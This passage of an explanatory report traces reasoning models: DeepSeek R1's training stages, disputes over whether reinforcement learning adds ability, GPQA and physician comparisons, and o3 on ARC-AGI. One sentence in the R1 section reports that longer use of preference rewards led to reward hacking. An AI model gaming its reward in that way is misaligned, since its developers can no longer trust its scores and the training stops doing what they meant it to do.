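R1-Zero trained for 10,400 such steps, generating about 5.3 million answers. Its average single-attempt score on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to 77.9%, slightly above the 74% OpenAI had reported for o1. Taking the most common answer from 16 attempts raised the score to 86.7%. On the hardest of the five levels of the MATH collection, its accuracy rose from about 55% to 90%.

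The answers also grew much longer, although training did not directly reward length. This was probably because longer chains of thought reached the right answer more often, so training made them more likely. DeepSeek caused part of the growth by doubling the maximum length from 32,768 to 65,536 tokens at about step 8,200, when both length and accuracy jumped.

Guo and colleagues highlighted an "aha moment" in an intermediate version of the model. While solving an equation with nested square roots, the model broke off and wrote "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It then went back to the start of the problem. The appendices of *DeepSeek-R1* report that words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as frequent during training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and became common after step 8,000.

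This is good evidence that reward alone can make a model check its work more often, but weaker evidence of a new skill. The rise in "wait" came at about the same time as the longer limit, and DeepSeek-V3-Base's training text already contained much step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek acknowledges that this text included web pages with many answers written by OpenAI's models, but says it did not add them on purpose.

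### From R1-Zero to R1

R1-Zero's output was hard to read and mixed English and Chinese in the same chain of thought. The model was also poor at ordinary requests. DeepSeek therefore built R1 in four stages, with an intermediate model after each of the first three.

The first stage used thousands of R1-Zero's correct answers. Human annotators rewrote some of them in a conversational style, a language model rewrote more in the same style, and people checked the results. DeepSeek then fine-tuned the base model to imitate these examples. The second stage was reinforcement learning as before, with an extra reward for keeping to one language.

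In the third stage, DeepSeek had the resulting model answer a large set of questions and kept about 600,000 correct answers. It added about 200,000 examples of writing, translation and other tasks, and fine-tuned the base model on the combined data. The fourth stage was more reinforcement learning, with added rewards from models trained to predict which answers people would prefer or consider safe. DeepSeek used these rewards for only the last 400 of 1,700 steps, because longer use led to reward hacking.

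| Model | Latest stage | AIME 2024 | Codeforces rating | AlpacaEval 2.0 (preference over a rival answer) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning only | 77.9% | 1,444 | 24.7% |
| R1 Dev1 | Fine-tuning on rewritten answers | 59.0% | 1,534 | 50.1% |
| R1 Dev2 | Reinforcement learning | 74.0% | 1,687 | 55.8% |
| R1 Dev3 | Fine-tuning on 800,000 examples | 78.1% | 1,746 | 62.1% |
| R1 | Reinforcement learning with preferences | 79.8% | 2,029 | 87.6% |

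R1-Zero already had most of R1's ability on the AIME. The later stages mainly made the model more useful and pleasant to read, though imitating the rewritten answers initially lowered the AIME score by 19 points. The first-person voice of R1's reasoning is also a product decision. DeepSeek warns that such patterns "primarily reflect DeepSeek-engineered heuristics" and may lead users to trust the model more than they should.

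R1 solved 75% of the problems on the 2025 AIME, which took place after its release, so memorization can explain little of its score. DeepSeek estimates that training R1 cost $294,000, assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU-hour. That figure excludes training the base model, which cost far more.

### Distillation into small models

DeepSeek also used the 800,000 examples to fine-tune six smaller models from Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama families. Training a small model on a stronger model's output is called distillation. The small model learns to imitate the stronger model's solutions, so it does not need to find good ones by trial and error.

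The smallest of the six, with 1.5 billion parameters, solved 28.9% of the 2024 AIME problems, compared with 9.3% for GPT-4o. It was not better overall, since it scored well below GPT-4o on LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems (16.9% against 32.9%). The version with 32 billion parameters scored 72.6% on the AIME. When DeepSeek instead trained a model of that size with reinforcement learning alone, that model scored 47.0%. At least in this comparison, a small model improved more by learning from a stronger model than by reinforcement learning alone.

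### The case that training only makes ability reliable

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, argue that the base model already had the ability before reinforcement learning. They compared models before and after this training using pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is right. If training creates new ability, the trained model should stay ahead even when both models get hundreds of attempts.

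Measuring pass@k with exactly k attempts gives noisy results. A better way is to draw a larger number n of attempts, count the c correct ones, and compute

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) ÷ C(n, k).

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k attempts from n, and C(n − c, k) is the number of ways to choose k from the n − c wrong ones. If one of four attempts is right, pass@2 is 1 − 3/6 = 50%. The model's score is the average over all problems.

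A model's score with one attempt per problem is a poor guide to its score with many. For example, a base model might have a 5% chance of solving any problem, while a trained model has a 90% chance on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest. With one attempt, the trained model would average 54% and the base model 5%. With 100 independent attempts, counting a problem as solved if any attempt is right, the base model would average about 99% and the trained model about 60%.

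| Attempts (k) | Base model | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 54% |
| 4 | 19% | 60% |
| 16 | 56% | 60% |
| 18 | 60.3% | 60.0% |
| 64 | 96% | 60% |

The trained model is far better for anyone who wants one answer, yet the base model overtakes it at the eighteenth attempt.

Yue and colleagues found curves of this kind in mathematics, programming and problems with images. For mathematics, they used Qwen2.5 base models with 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters and a Llama 3.1 base model with 8 billion. They compared each with a version that other researchers had trained by reinforcement learning. Both models in a pair got the same prompt, without worked examples, and up to 1,024 attempts per problem. The trained models did better with few attempts, but the base models overtook them after tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics questions, the 32-billion-parameter base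 model was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts.

On the 2024 AIME, a 7-billion-parameter base model solved 23 of the 30 problems at least once. After reinforcement learning, the model solved 19 of those 23 and no others. In a sample of programming problems, the base model solved 23 and the trained model solved 20, including only one that the base model had not solved.

They also followed one model through training with GRPO, using problems from a collection called Omni-MATH.

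| Training steps | Training problems, pass@1 | Training problems, pass@256 | Test problems, pass@1 | Test problems, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.9% | 67.2% | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| 150 | 26.1% | 66.3% | 25.1% | 68.3% |
| 300 | 33.6% | 65.3% | 27.1% | 66.6% |
| 450 | 42.5% | 64.3% | 28.3% | 63.9% |

Yue and colleagues explain this result by how the training works. Reward can only strengthen answers that the model has produced, and there are so many possible texts that the model will hardly ever produce a good solution unless pretraining made it at least somewhat likely. Distillation avoids this problem because the teacher supplies solutions that the student would not have found. As a result, the curve of a model distilled from R1 stayed above its base model's throughout their tests.

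Guo and colleagues at DeepSeek similarly conclude that pretrained models "inherently have substantial potential" for complex reasoning, which reinforcement learning unlocks.

The evidence that training narrows a model's range is weaker than the evidence that it fails to widen it. In the table above, the loss at 256 attempts is only about one point after 150 steps. Yue and colleagues tried six training algorithms, and one of them, Reinforce++, finished slightly above the base model at 256 attempts on all three sets of problems, though the differences are under one point and too small to show a real gain or loss.

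### Lucky answers and longer training

Random guessing has about a 64% chance of getting an AIME problem right at least once in 1,024 attempts. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that pass@k gives base models credit for such lucky guesses. They propose a stricter measure, CoT-Pass@K, which counts an attempt only if both the answer and the chain of thought are correct.

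There were too many chains to read by hand, so Wen and colleagues had a small model distilled from a later version of R1 judge each one several times. On ordinary pass@k, their 32-billion base model caught up with its trained version, as Yue and colleagues had found. On the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, up to 1,024 attempts. Training made little difference on two easier collections and brought no improvement on Minerva. Wen and colleagues suggest that the Minerva questions, many of them in physics, were too unlike the training problems.

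They also offer a proof that rewarding only final answers favours sound reasoning, as long as sound reasoning reaches the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does. Let α be the chance that a sound chain of thought ends in the right answer, β the chance that a flawed one does, and p the share of chains that are sound. In a large group whose rewards have standard deviation σ, the average advantage is (1 − p)(α − β) ÷ σ for a sound chain and −p(α − β) ÷ σ for a flawed one. If α is 0.9, β is 0.1 and p is 0.2, the advantages are about +1.46 and −0.36.

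The proof explains how good reasoning becomes more common, which Yue and colleagues do not deny. It does not settle the dispute, because it requires some sound chains to exist already, and if p is zero there are none to reward.

The experimental result challenges them more, but it depends on judgements by a model that makes mistakes. Yue and colleagues had anticipated the objection and read chains of thought themselves. On the hardest AIME problems that the base model solved, they found at least one sound chain for five of the six they could classify, compared with four of six for the trained model. These samples are very small, and the two groups tested different models. Luck also cannot explain the programming results, because a guess is very unlikely to pass a full set of tests.

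Another reply is that the training was too short. In the 450-step experiment, the model produced about 460,000 answers, less than a tenth of R1-Zero's total. ProRL (Liu, Diao and colleagues, 2025) trained for longer and on more varied tasks. According to Wen and colleagues' summary, it found new patterns of reasoning but also some loss in pass@k, so it supports both sides.

*AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) describes another long training run, in which a 7-billion-parameter model's AIME score rose from 55% to 62% within 500 steps after its developers doubled the length limit to 16,000 tokens. According to Wen and colleagues, the developers also found significant gains in pass@k up to 1,024 attempts, including a lasting lead in programming. This is probably the best evidence from 2025 that reinforcement learning can extend the range of problems a model can solve.

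### What the work of 2026 adds

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, looked for the exact places where training makes a difference. They trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 base model with GRPO, which raised its score on 120 AIME problems from 10.0% to 19.3%. Then they had the base model write the answers again, but inserted the trained model's most probable next token wherever it differed from the base model's.

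This happened at about 4% of positions. The score rose to 18.4%, which recovers 90.5% of the gain from training. The answers also became almost as long as the trained model's, though the base model generated 96% of the tokens.

The trained model nearly always began with "Alright", and, surprisingly, forcing the base model to start with that word recovered 35% of the gain. The rest depended on better choices later in the response. Inserting words such as "Wait" by fixed rules did not have the same benefit, which suggests that R1-Zero's "aha" vocabulary was more a sign of better reasoning than a cause of it.

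These results fit the view that the base model already has most of what it needs, but they count against the simplest version of that view, in which training only exaggerates the base model's existing tendencies. Zhang and colleagues tested that version with a sampling method that favours answers to which the base model already assigns high probability. It brought no consistent gain on the AIME. Using the base model's first choice at the points of disagreement recovered only a small part of the remaining gain. So the training had improved the model's choices at a few decisive points.

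The mixture of the two models also kept more variety, solving 67.5% of the problems with 256 attempts, compared with 61.4% for the trained model. Some loss of range therefore seems avoidable. *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) reaches a similar view. According to the paper, the loss occurs on problems that the base model solves only occasionally, where training can commit the model to one approach too early. The paper proposes a way to protect those rare solutions but does not claim that it finds new ones.

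*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) argues that training with a curriculum can take a model beyond the abilities of its base model. In standard training, a model learns nothing from problems at the edge of its ability because every attempt at them fails, as the zero in the first row of the GRPO table shows. A curriculum arranges the training so that these problems come within reach.

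### What would settle the dispute

Both sides need to fix the number of attempts in advance. A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so a base model could solve every problem with unlimited attempts. The claim that the ability was "already there" would then be true of any skill. Yue and colleagues recognize this and argue that 128 or 1,024 attempts is a realistic limit.

To show that training creates ability, researchers would need problems that the trained model solves and the base model does not, even when both get the same large number of attempts. *Flat-RLVR* (2026) has a suitable way to count them. It gives each model 256 attempts and sorts problems into those both models solve, those only the base model solves ("forgotten"), those only the trained model solves ("newly solved"), and those neither solves. The problems should be new, and guessing should not be enough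 to solve them.

Chance can also make a problem look newly solved. A base model that solves a problem once in 200 attempts on average will fail all of 256 attempts about 28% of the time. A convincing result would therefore need more newly solved problems than appear when the same base model is tested twice.

To show that training only makes existing ability more reliable, researchers would have to find that the base model can produce sound solutions to nearly every problem the trained model can solve, even after much longer training. So far, the direct comparisons by Yue and colleagues, Wen and colleagues, and Zhang and colleagues cover models with at most 32 billion parameters. R1-Zero, which DeepSeek has released, would be a better test, but it has 671 billion parameters, so generating hundreds of long answers per problem would be expensive.

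The dispute matters less for comparisons with people sitting an exam, because R1-Zero made its large gain on the AIME with single attempts. It matters more for problems unlike any in the training data. If reinforcement learning mostly selects among solutions that a base model can already produce, a reasoning model's ability to solve such problems depends largely on its pretraining.

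## Tests against experts: GPQA and medical cases

Contest problems require little specialist knowledge, so even a very high score on them does not show that a model matches someone with a doctorate, the comparison OpenAI's spokesperson had used to explain level two. To test for that, OpenAI used a set of science questions called GPQA, and in September 2024 it announced that o1 "exceeds human PhD-level accuracy" on them. Medical researchers soon made a more realistic comparison, using cases that practising physicians had also worked on.

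### How GPQA's developers chose the questions

David Rein and colleagues released GPQA, short for Graduate-Level Google-Proof Q&A, in November 2023. They paid specialists in biology, physics and chemistry to write difficult multiple-choice questions with four answers each. A second specialist in the same field tried each question and commented on it, the writer revised it, and a third specialist tried the new version. Three skilled people from outside the field also tried it, with unrestricted web access. Pay averaged almost $100 an hour, with large bonuses for correct answers, and the project cost about $120,000.

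The outsiders answered 34% of the questions correctly despite spending more than 30 minutes on each, according to the summary in *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (2026). Random guessing would score 25%, so they did about as well as someone who can solve 12% of the questions and guesses the rest. The questions are called "Google-proof" because outsiders score this low even with that much time.

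The specialists who checked the questions chose the official answer 65% of the time. In a quarter of the remaining cases, they acknowledged or described a mistake of their own. Counting those cases as agreement with the question writers raises the rate to about 74% (0.65 + 0.25 × 0.35). The other 26% could be faulty questions or mistakes that the specialists did not notice.

Most developers report scores on GPQA Diamond, a subset of 198 questions that most of the outsiders answered incorrectly. Both specialists who checked a question also had to answer it correctly, or one had to answer correctly while the other made a clear, demonstrable mistake.

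### Two scores for human experts

In the GPQA paper, specialists score about 81% on Diamond. This overestimates how well experts in general would do, because the developers used those specialists' answers to choose the questions.

Suppose that every expert has a 65% chance of answering any question correctly. Two experts would both be right on about 42% of the questions, and exactly one would be right on about 46%. If the developers kept all of the first group and a quarter of the second, these two experts would score 89% on the selected questions, while a new expert would still score 65%. In practice, new experts should do a little better than 65%, because the selection also removes some bad questions. The selection lowers the outsiders' score, because it drops questions that most of them got right.

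OpenAI avoided this problem by recruiting its own experts with PhDs to answer the Diamond questions. insidejob's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), a ranking of models, lists a score of 69.7% for "PhD-level experts", which is probably the recruits' score. o1 scored 77.3% with single attempts, so it beat the new experts but not the specialists who had helped to select the questions. The comparison with the new experts is fairer, but OpenAI did not state in its announcement how many people it recruited, how it paid them or how long they had, which could all have affected their score.

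### How much o1's 77.3% can show

A score on 198 questions is uncertain because a different set of similar questions would give a somewhat different result. For a score of 77.3%, the standard error, the typical size of this variation, is √(0.773 × 0.227 ÷ 198) ≈ 3.0 percentage points. Epoch AI, a research group that runs its own tests of models, found standard errors of 2.6 to 2.7 points for several models.

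If the recruited experts scored 69.7%, o1 led by 7.6 points. The standard error of that difference is about 4.4 points if the two scores vary independently, so the lead could be partly luck. But the model and the experts answered the same questions, which probably makes the true standard error smaller.

The scores by subject are much less even than the average suggests.

| Subject | Questions | GPT-4o | o1 | Standard error of o1's score |
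|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physics | 86 | 59.5% | 92.8% | 2.8 points |
| Chemistry | 93 | 40.2% | 64.7% | 5.0 points |
| Biology | 19 | 61.6% | 69.2% | 10.6 points |
| All | 198 | 50.6% | 77.3% | 3.0 points |

o1's lead over the experts' average comes entirely from physics. In chemistry it scored below that average, and the 19 biology questions are too few to support any conclusion. A possible reason is that physics problems more often come down to a long calculation, which is what reinforcement learning on mathematics trains, while the other subjects depend more on knowing particular facts. Chemistry still improved by 24 points over GPT-4o, so the training helped there too.

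Taking the most common of 64 answers raised o1's GPQA score by less than one point, compared with about nine points on the AIME. An AIME problem has about a thousand possible wrong answers, but a GPQA question has only three, and o1 seems to have chosen the same wrong one fairly consistently.

OpenAI qualified its claim later in the announcement, saying the result did not make o1 more capable than a PhD in all respects, only "more proficient in solving some problems that a PhD would be expected to solve". This is a reasonable description of the evidence, and much narrower than what "PhD-level" came to mean in general use. A multiple-choice test does not measure most of what someone does to earn a doctorate, such as finding a question worth asking and working on it for years.

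### GPQA in 2026

Later reasoning models clearly beat experts on these questions. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, scored 96.0%, or about 190 of the 198 questions, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 95.3% in the same comparison. In Vals AI's *GPQA Diamond* (2026), three models from different companies scored within one point of each other. Vals AI has stopped running the test because it no longer distinguishes between new models.

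Faulty questions may account for some of the few points that remain. Diamond can still contain a question with a wrong official answer if the specialists agreed with it for the wrong reasons. *Truncated Reasoning Under a Budget* (2026) checked three suspicious questions by hand. One probably has a wrong official answer, one is ambiguous and one lists the same wrong option twice. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) searched statistically for questions on which stronger models tend to agree on an answer other than the official one. It flagged 6 of the 165 it examined, but this pattern can also occur when a well-designed wrong option misleads the models.

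Some faulty questions still have an answer that experts can find. One physics question attributes a set of operators to a quantum state when they describe a process acting on it, but an expert could work out the intended answer by elimination. Above a certain score, a model may gain points mainly by getting better at inferring what the writer of a faulty question meant. GPT-6 Astra missed only about eight questions, so scores on GPQA Diamond have probably reached that range.

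### Six experiments with physicians

Diagnosis is closer to an expert's daily work than a multiple-choice exam, because doctors don't choose from a list of answers. Brodeur, Buckley and colleagues (2026) compared o1-preview or o1 with physicians in six experiments, published in Science as *Performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks*. They had called the results superhuman in a preprint, *Superhuman performance of a large language model on the reasoning tasks* (2024), but dropped the word from the journal version.

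The first experiment used 143 difficult cases from the New England Journal of Medicine, whose cases have been a standard test of diagnostic software since the 1950s. For each case, o1-preview produced a differential diagnosis, a ranked list of conditions that could explain the patient's illness. The correct diagnosis was on the list in 78.3% of cases and ranked first in 52%. On 101 of the cases, the model outperformed physicians from an earlier study. It was slightly less accurate on cases published after its training data ended (73.5%, against 79.8% before). The difference could easily be chance, so exposure to the cases during training probably explains little of the result.

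The table shows three other experiments in which human graders marked the answers. The physicians' results come from earlier studies of the same cases.

| Task | Cases | o1-preview | GPT-4 | Physicians |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Explaining a diagnosis in writing (answers with full marks) | 20, each in four stages | 78 of 80 | 47 of 80 | 28 of 80 fully qualified, 16 of 72 in training |
| Deciding what to do next for a patient (median score) | 5 | 89% | 42% | 34% |
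| Diagnosing unpublished cases (median score) | 6 | 97% | 92% | 74% |

The last row covers only six cases, so it does not show a clear win. Brodeur and colleagues estimate the lead over physicians at 20.2 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.4 to 40.9. The lead over GPT-4 was 4.4 points and even less certain. In the 20 staged cases, o1-preview listed a median of 92% of the diagnoses that a doctor must not miss, but this was not significantly better than GPT-4 or either group of physicians. Catching these diagnoses matters more than full marks for written reasoning, because missing one can kill a patient.

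Most of the "hundreds of physicians" in Brodeur and colleagues' baseline took part in only one experiment, in which 492 physicians and 61 nurse practitioners or physician assistants estimated the probability of a disease before and after a test. In that experiment, o1-preview did about as well as GPT-4 and was only modestly better overall, although it clearly beat both GPT-4 and the clinicians on one heart case. Its large gain in deciding what to do next comes from an experiment with five cases and 92 physicians.

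### Patients in a Boston emergency department

The sixth experiment is the strongest because the model and the physicians worked on the same new cases and the graders did not know who had written which answer. It used the records of 76 patients, chosen at random from those admitted to a general ward or intensive care through the emergency department at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. o1, GPT-4o and two specialists in internal medicine each wrote a differential diagnosis at three points: on arrival, after an emergency physician had seen the patient, and on admission.

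To hide the source, Brodeur and colleagues used software to extract the diagnoses from each answer, spell out abbreviations and produce a list of at most five diagnoses. An emergency physician compared 100 of these lists with the originals and found one error. Two other physicians, who had established the final diagnosis from the full record, then scored each list. A list passed if it contained the exact diagnosis or one very close to it.

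| Stage | o1 | Physician 1 | Physician 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival | 67.1% (51 of 76) | 55.3% (42) | 50.0% (38) |
| After the emergency physician's examination | 72.4% (55) | 61.8% (47) | 52.6% (40) |
| Admission | 81.6% (62) | 78.9% (60) | 69.7% (53) |

When patients arrived, and their records held little more than a nurse's note and vital signs, o1 succeeded with nine more of them than the better physician did. By admission, its lead had shrunk to two patients. Brodeur and colleagues found statistically significant differences only at the first two stages.

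The blinding worked well but perhaps not perfectly. One grader answered "can't tell" for 83.6% of the lists and correctly identified the source of 15.2%. If both percentages refer to all the lists, nearly all his guesses were right. The graders were also members of the research team, and they initially gave the same score to only 54% of the lists. These problems probably don't explain a lead of nine patients, but independent graders would have made the result more convincing.

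### Objections from other physicians and researchers

Several critics object to the experiments' scoring. allenlimd, in *Enumeration Versus Reasoning in Large Language Model AI Clinical Benchmarks*, points out that the marking scheme for the next-step cases rewards long answers. One question, on unexplained weight loss, offers 19 points across 22 items and deducts none for unnecessary or wrong tests. In one of the journal cases, o1-preview proposed more than 30 tests, including a bone marrow biopsy, for a patient with Crohn's disease, and the graders still marked the plan as helpful. Ordering all of these tests would expose the patient to pain, cost and delay.

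This seriously weakens the most often quoted comparison, 89% with 34%. It weakens the emergency department results much less, since nobody there could list more than five diagnoses.

The choice of physicians is another problem. *Did AI really beat ER doctors at ER triage?*, from youcanknowthings, objects that internists do not normally assess patients on arrival, while emergency physicians do so constantly and have more practice with scant information. The largest gap between the AI and the physicians appeared at this stage. Two physicians are also too few to represent a profession, and these two differed from each other by 4 to 7 patients at each stage.

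Other critics question how much of a doctor's work the test covered. In Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study evaluating performance of a large language model*, several outside specialists note that the model worked only from text. It did not examine anyone, look at a scan or choose which questions to ask. Wei Xing of the University of Sheffield adds that the study does not show where the model fails, for example whether its errors are more common among elderly patients or people who do not speak English.

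The two physicians faced the same restriction, which was fair in one sense but took away a skill that doctors have and the model lacked. At the later stages, the physicians and the model also read the treating doctors' findings and assessments, so those doctors had already gathered and interpreted much of the evidence.

Brodeur and colleagues concede many of these points. They call the emergency department experiment a proof of concept and acknowledge that decisions there are often more about urgency and immediate treatment than the exact diagnosis. Adam Rodman, one of the senior researchers, told Narang for *Can Humanlike Reasoning Be Replicated in Large Language Models for Clinical Decision-Making?* (2026) that the study shows the models' diagnostic performance is not just a product of tidy written cases. He sees the technology as a second pair of eyes and does not think it can replace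 doctors, because it is poor at gathering information from many sources, such as a conversation, an examination and a call to a colleague.

That reply seems right about what the emergency department experiment adds, because hospital records are messier than teaching cases and o1 did well with them. But the study's abstract states that the model outperformed physicians in all experiments, which is hard to reconcile with the results on unpublished cases and on diagnoses a doctor must not miss.

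### From a good diagnosis to better care

A model that diagnoses well on its own may not help a doctor much, as two randomised trials with GPT-4, a chat model, illustrate. These trials also supplied the physicians' scores for two of the experiments above. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024), 50 physicians diagnosed written cases. Those with access to GPT-4 had a median score of 76%, against 74% for those with only conventional resources. GPT-4 alone scored 92%.

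In *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* (2025), 92 physicians worked on the next-step cases. Their median score was 41% with GPT-4 and 34% without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 42%. Xing takes the similar scores of GPT-4 and the doctors using it as a sign that doctors may defer to the model without thinking independently. The diagnosis trial is evidence against this, since doctors who copied GPT-4's answers would have scored far above 76%.

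These trials used written cases and took place before reasoning models were widely available, so they don't show whether o1 or its successors improve care. Brodeur and colleagues want hospitals to test that in prospective trials, which would follow patients from the start and measure safety, efficiency and cost as well as accuracy. Rodman considers catching a doctor's error before it does harm the most obvious use. A trial of that use would also have to count false alarms, because frequent ones could lead to more tests and slower treatment.

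### What a fair human baseline needs

A fair comparison between models and experts requires people who know the specific topic being tested, because someone with a doctorate in chemistry may know little about a neighbouring branch of the subject. *SciPredict* (2026), which tests whether models can predict the results of experiments, therefore matched each participant's expertise to the topic of the question. In a second round, it also gave participants the same background information as the models.

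The participants need a reason to try hard. GPQA's developers offered bonuses for correct answers, and the outsiders spent more time on the questions than the developers had planned. A physician who writes more than 200 second opinions for a study, none of which affect a patient, may pay less attention to each one than to a real case. Boredom does not affect a model's answers over a long session, so a model could outscore the participants just because they got bored.

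People and models should also have the same tools, or at least the tools each would normally use. Physicians ordinarily have reference works and colleagues to consult, and chemists have databases. To compare what each can do unaided, as in the spokesperson's version of level two, the developer has to restrict the model's tools as well.

Time affects how well both people and models perform, yet few researchers report it. *HumanVQA* (2026) reviewed reports on 101 tests of models that work with images and text. Only 49 included a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit. OpenAI ran o1 at its highest setting for test-time compute, so a fair comparison would give people as much time as they could usefully spend. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard for tests of models in chemistry and biology, asks developers to state how many participants they had, how they recruited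 them, and what qualifications and resources the participants had.

Finally, researchers have to decide how to combine many people's answers into one score. *Comparative analysis of multimodal large language models GPT-4o and o1 versus clinicians* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) compared the models with the majority vote of clinicians on 1,426 case questions. A majority vote is the human equivalent of cons@64, and it can score much higher than the average clinician.

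In *ChemExplain* (2026), a set of questions about chemical explanations, eight chemists answered 600 of the questions and averaged 73.3%. One of them scored 94.1% in his own field. On 94.0% of the questions, at least five of the eight chose the official answer. A model that scored 85% would be well ahead of the average chemist but well behind both the specialist and the panel's majority.

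## o3 on ARC-AGI, and the later versions of the test

GPQA and the medical cases test specialist knowledge, much of which a model can learn from its training text. Such knowledge is of little use on ARC-AGI, a test of coloured-grid puzzles that the AI researcher François Chollet published in 2019. Ordinary people can solve the puzzles, but language models did badly on them for five years. In December 2024, a preview version of OpenAI's o3 reached scores comparable with people's. This seemed to support the claim of "human-level problem solving" in a stronger sense than exam scores could, because Chollet had designed the puzzles to be unlike anything in a model's training data. He and his colleagues have since released two harder versions, and models' scores on both have risen from near zero to very high.

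### An ARC task

Chollet called the test the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), and its first version is now known as ARC-AGI-1. Each task usually shows two to five pairs of grids. In every pair, the same unstated rule turns the input grid into the output grid. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new input. Grids have up to 30 rows and 30 columns, and each cell has one of ten colours. An answer counts only if every cell is right, and the solver gets two attempts. People see the colours, while models usually receive the grids as digits.

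Here is an invented task with very small grids, in which 0 stands for an empty cell.

| Row | Example 1, input | Example 1, output | Example 2, input | Example 2, output | Test input | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 5 0 | 0 0 0 |
| Middle | 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 | 0 0 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 | 0 5 0 |
| Bottom | 0 0 0 | 0 2 0 | 0 0 0 | 3 0 4 | 0 0 0 | 0 6 0 |

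Most people would see blocks falling to the floor and leave the 5 resting on the 6. The rule "move every number to the bottom row" also fits both examples, but it fails on the test input because it would put two numbers in the same cell.

Chollet built the test around a definition of intelligence as efficiency in acquiring new skills. By that definition, a high score at something a system has practised millions of times is little evidence of intelligence, because enough practice can produce skill at almost anything. Every task in the test therefore has its own rule. According to *ARC Prize 2025* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2026), a solver needs only the knowledge children usually have by the age of four, such as a grasp of objects, counting and simple geometry.

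The test has 400 public training tasks, 400 public evaluation tasks and 100 private ones for competitions. In 2024 ARC Prize, the foundation that Chollet started with Mike Knoop, added 100 "semi-private" tasks for testing commercial models. It does not publish these tasks, but has to send them to the companies' servers to run the test.

Estimates of human performance on ARC-AGI vary widely. Two people who tried the private tasks scored 97% and 98%. In *H-ARC*, LeGris and Vong (2024) tested 1,729 people on the public tasks and found average scores of 76.2% on the training set and 64.2% on the harder evaluation set.

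Software did much worse for years. The winner of the first competition, in 2020, solved 20% of the private tasks by trying large numbers of possible programs. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet, Knoop and colleagues, 2025) reports that developers then made language models more than 10,000 times larger with little effect on the scores. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024. The best entry in the 2024 competition scored 55.5%. Its team trained the model further on each puzzle's examples before it answered.

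### o3-preview in December 2024

ARC Prize tested o3-preview at two settings chosen by OpenAI, with 6 and 1,024 samples per task. The results below come from ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). The figures for tokens, cost and time are for the semi-private tasks.

| Samples per task | Score on 100 semi-private tasks | Score on 400 public tasks | Tokens per task | Cost per task | Time per task |
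|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 75.7% | 82.8% | 335,000 | $26 | 1.3 minutes |
| 1,024 | 87.5% | 91.5% | 57 million | $4,560 | 13.8 minutes |

OpenAI never sold o3-preview, so its costs are estimates. An early estimate was about $200 per task with 6 samples and $20,000 with 1,024. ARC Prize later settled on a lower estimate, based on o3-pro's price of $80 per million tokens. Even by that estimate, the model cost about 5 times as much as a person when it used 6 samples, and about 900 times as much when it used 1,024. ARC Prize had paid people roughly $5 per task.

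Each sample took about 56,000 tokens at both settings, so the extra computation went into more attempts rather than longer ones. Using 171 times as much computation raised the score by 11.8 points, or about 5 points for each tenfold increase. ARC Prize did not explain how the system chose its answers from the samples. The system may have used a vote, as in OpenAI's tests on the AIME.

Whether these scores are "human-level" depends on which people they are compared with. On the public evaluation tasks, o3-preview scored well above the average person in LeGris and Vong's study, even with six samples. Its best score on the semi-private tasks was lower than the scores of the two people who had tried the private tasks. Chollet called the result "a genuine breakthrough" and wrote that o3 was "arguably approaching human-level performance" on this kind of puzzle.

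### Chollet's explanation

In the same post, Chollet suggested why o3 did so much better than earlier models, but warned that he could only speculate about how it worked. He thinks of a chat model as a store of millions of small programs, or learned procedures for transforming text. A prompt retrieves one of them and the model applies it. This works for familiar requests, but a new puzzle requires a new combination of programs. For the falling blocks above, a solver might combine procedures for picking out objects, moving them down and noticing collisions.

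o3, he suggested, searches through many possible chains of thought, each of which amounts to a program written in ordinary language. A second model presumably judges which of them look promising. He compared this with AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind system that searches through possible moves in board games.

He saw two weaknesses in such a system. First, its programs are written in words, so a computer can't run them and compare their output with the examples, as it can with ordinary programs. Another model has to judge them, and its judgement may be wrong on unfamiliar problems. Second, he thought o3 depended on chains of thought that human experts had written or labelled.

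A month later, DeepSeek described R1-Zero, which needed no such examples. This is evidence against the last point as a claim about reasoning models in general. R1-Zero could also change course within a single chain of thought, without a separate search. Chollet attributed o3's enormous token use to the number of paths a search has to explore, but 1,024 ordinary attempts would use just as many tokens. o3 could still have used a hidden search, and in April 2025 ARC Prize still described its mechanism as a matter of speculation.

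His broader claim, that models need to work on a new problem while answering, has held up better. According to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), ARC Prize's paper on the third version of the test, the newest models still did poorly on ARC-AGI-1 in March 2026 when they answered without doing this work.

### What weakened the result

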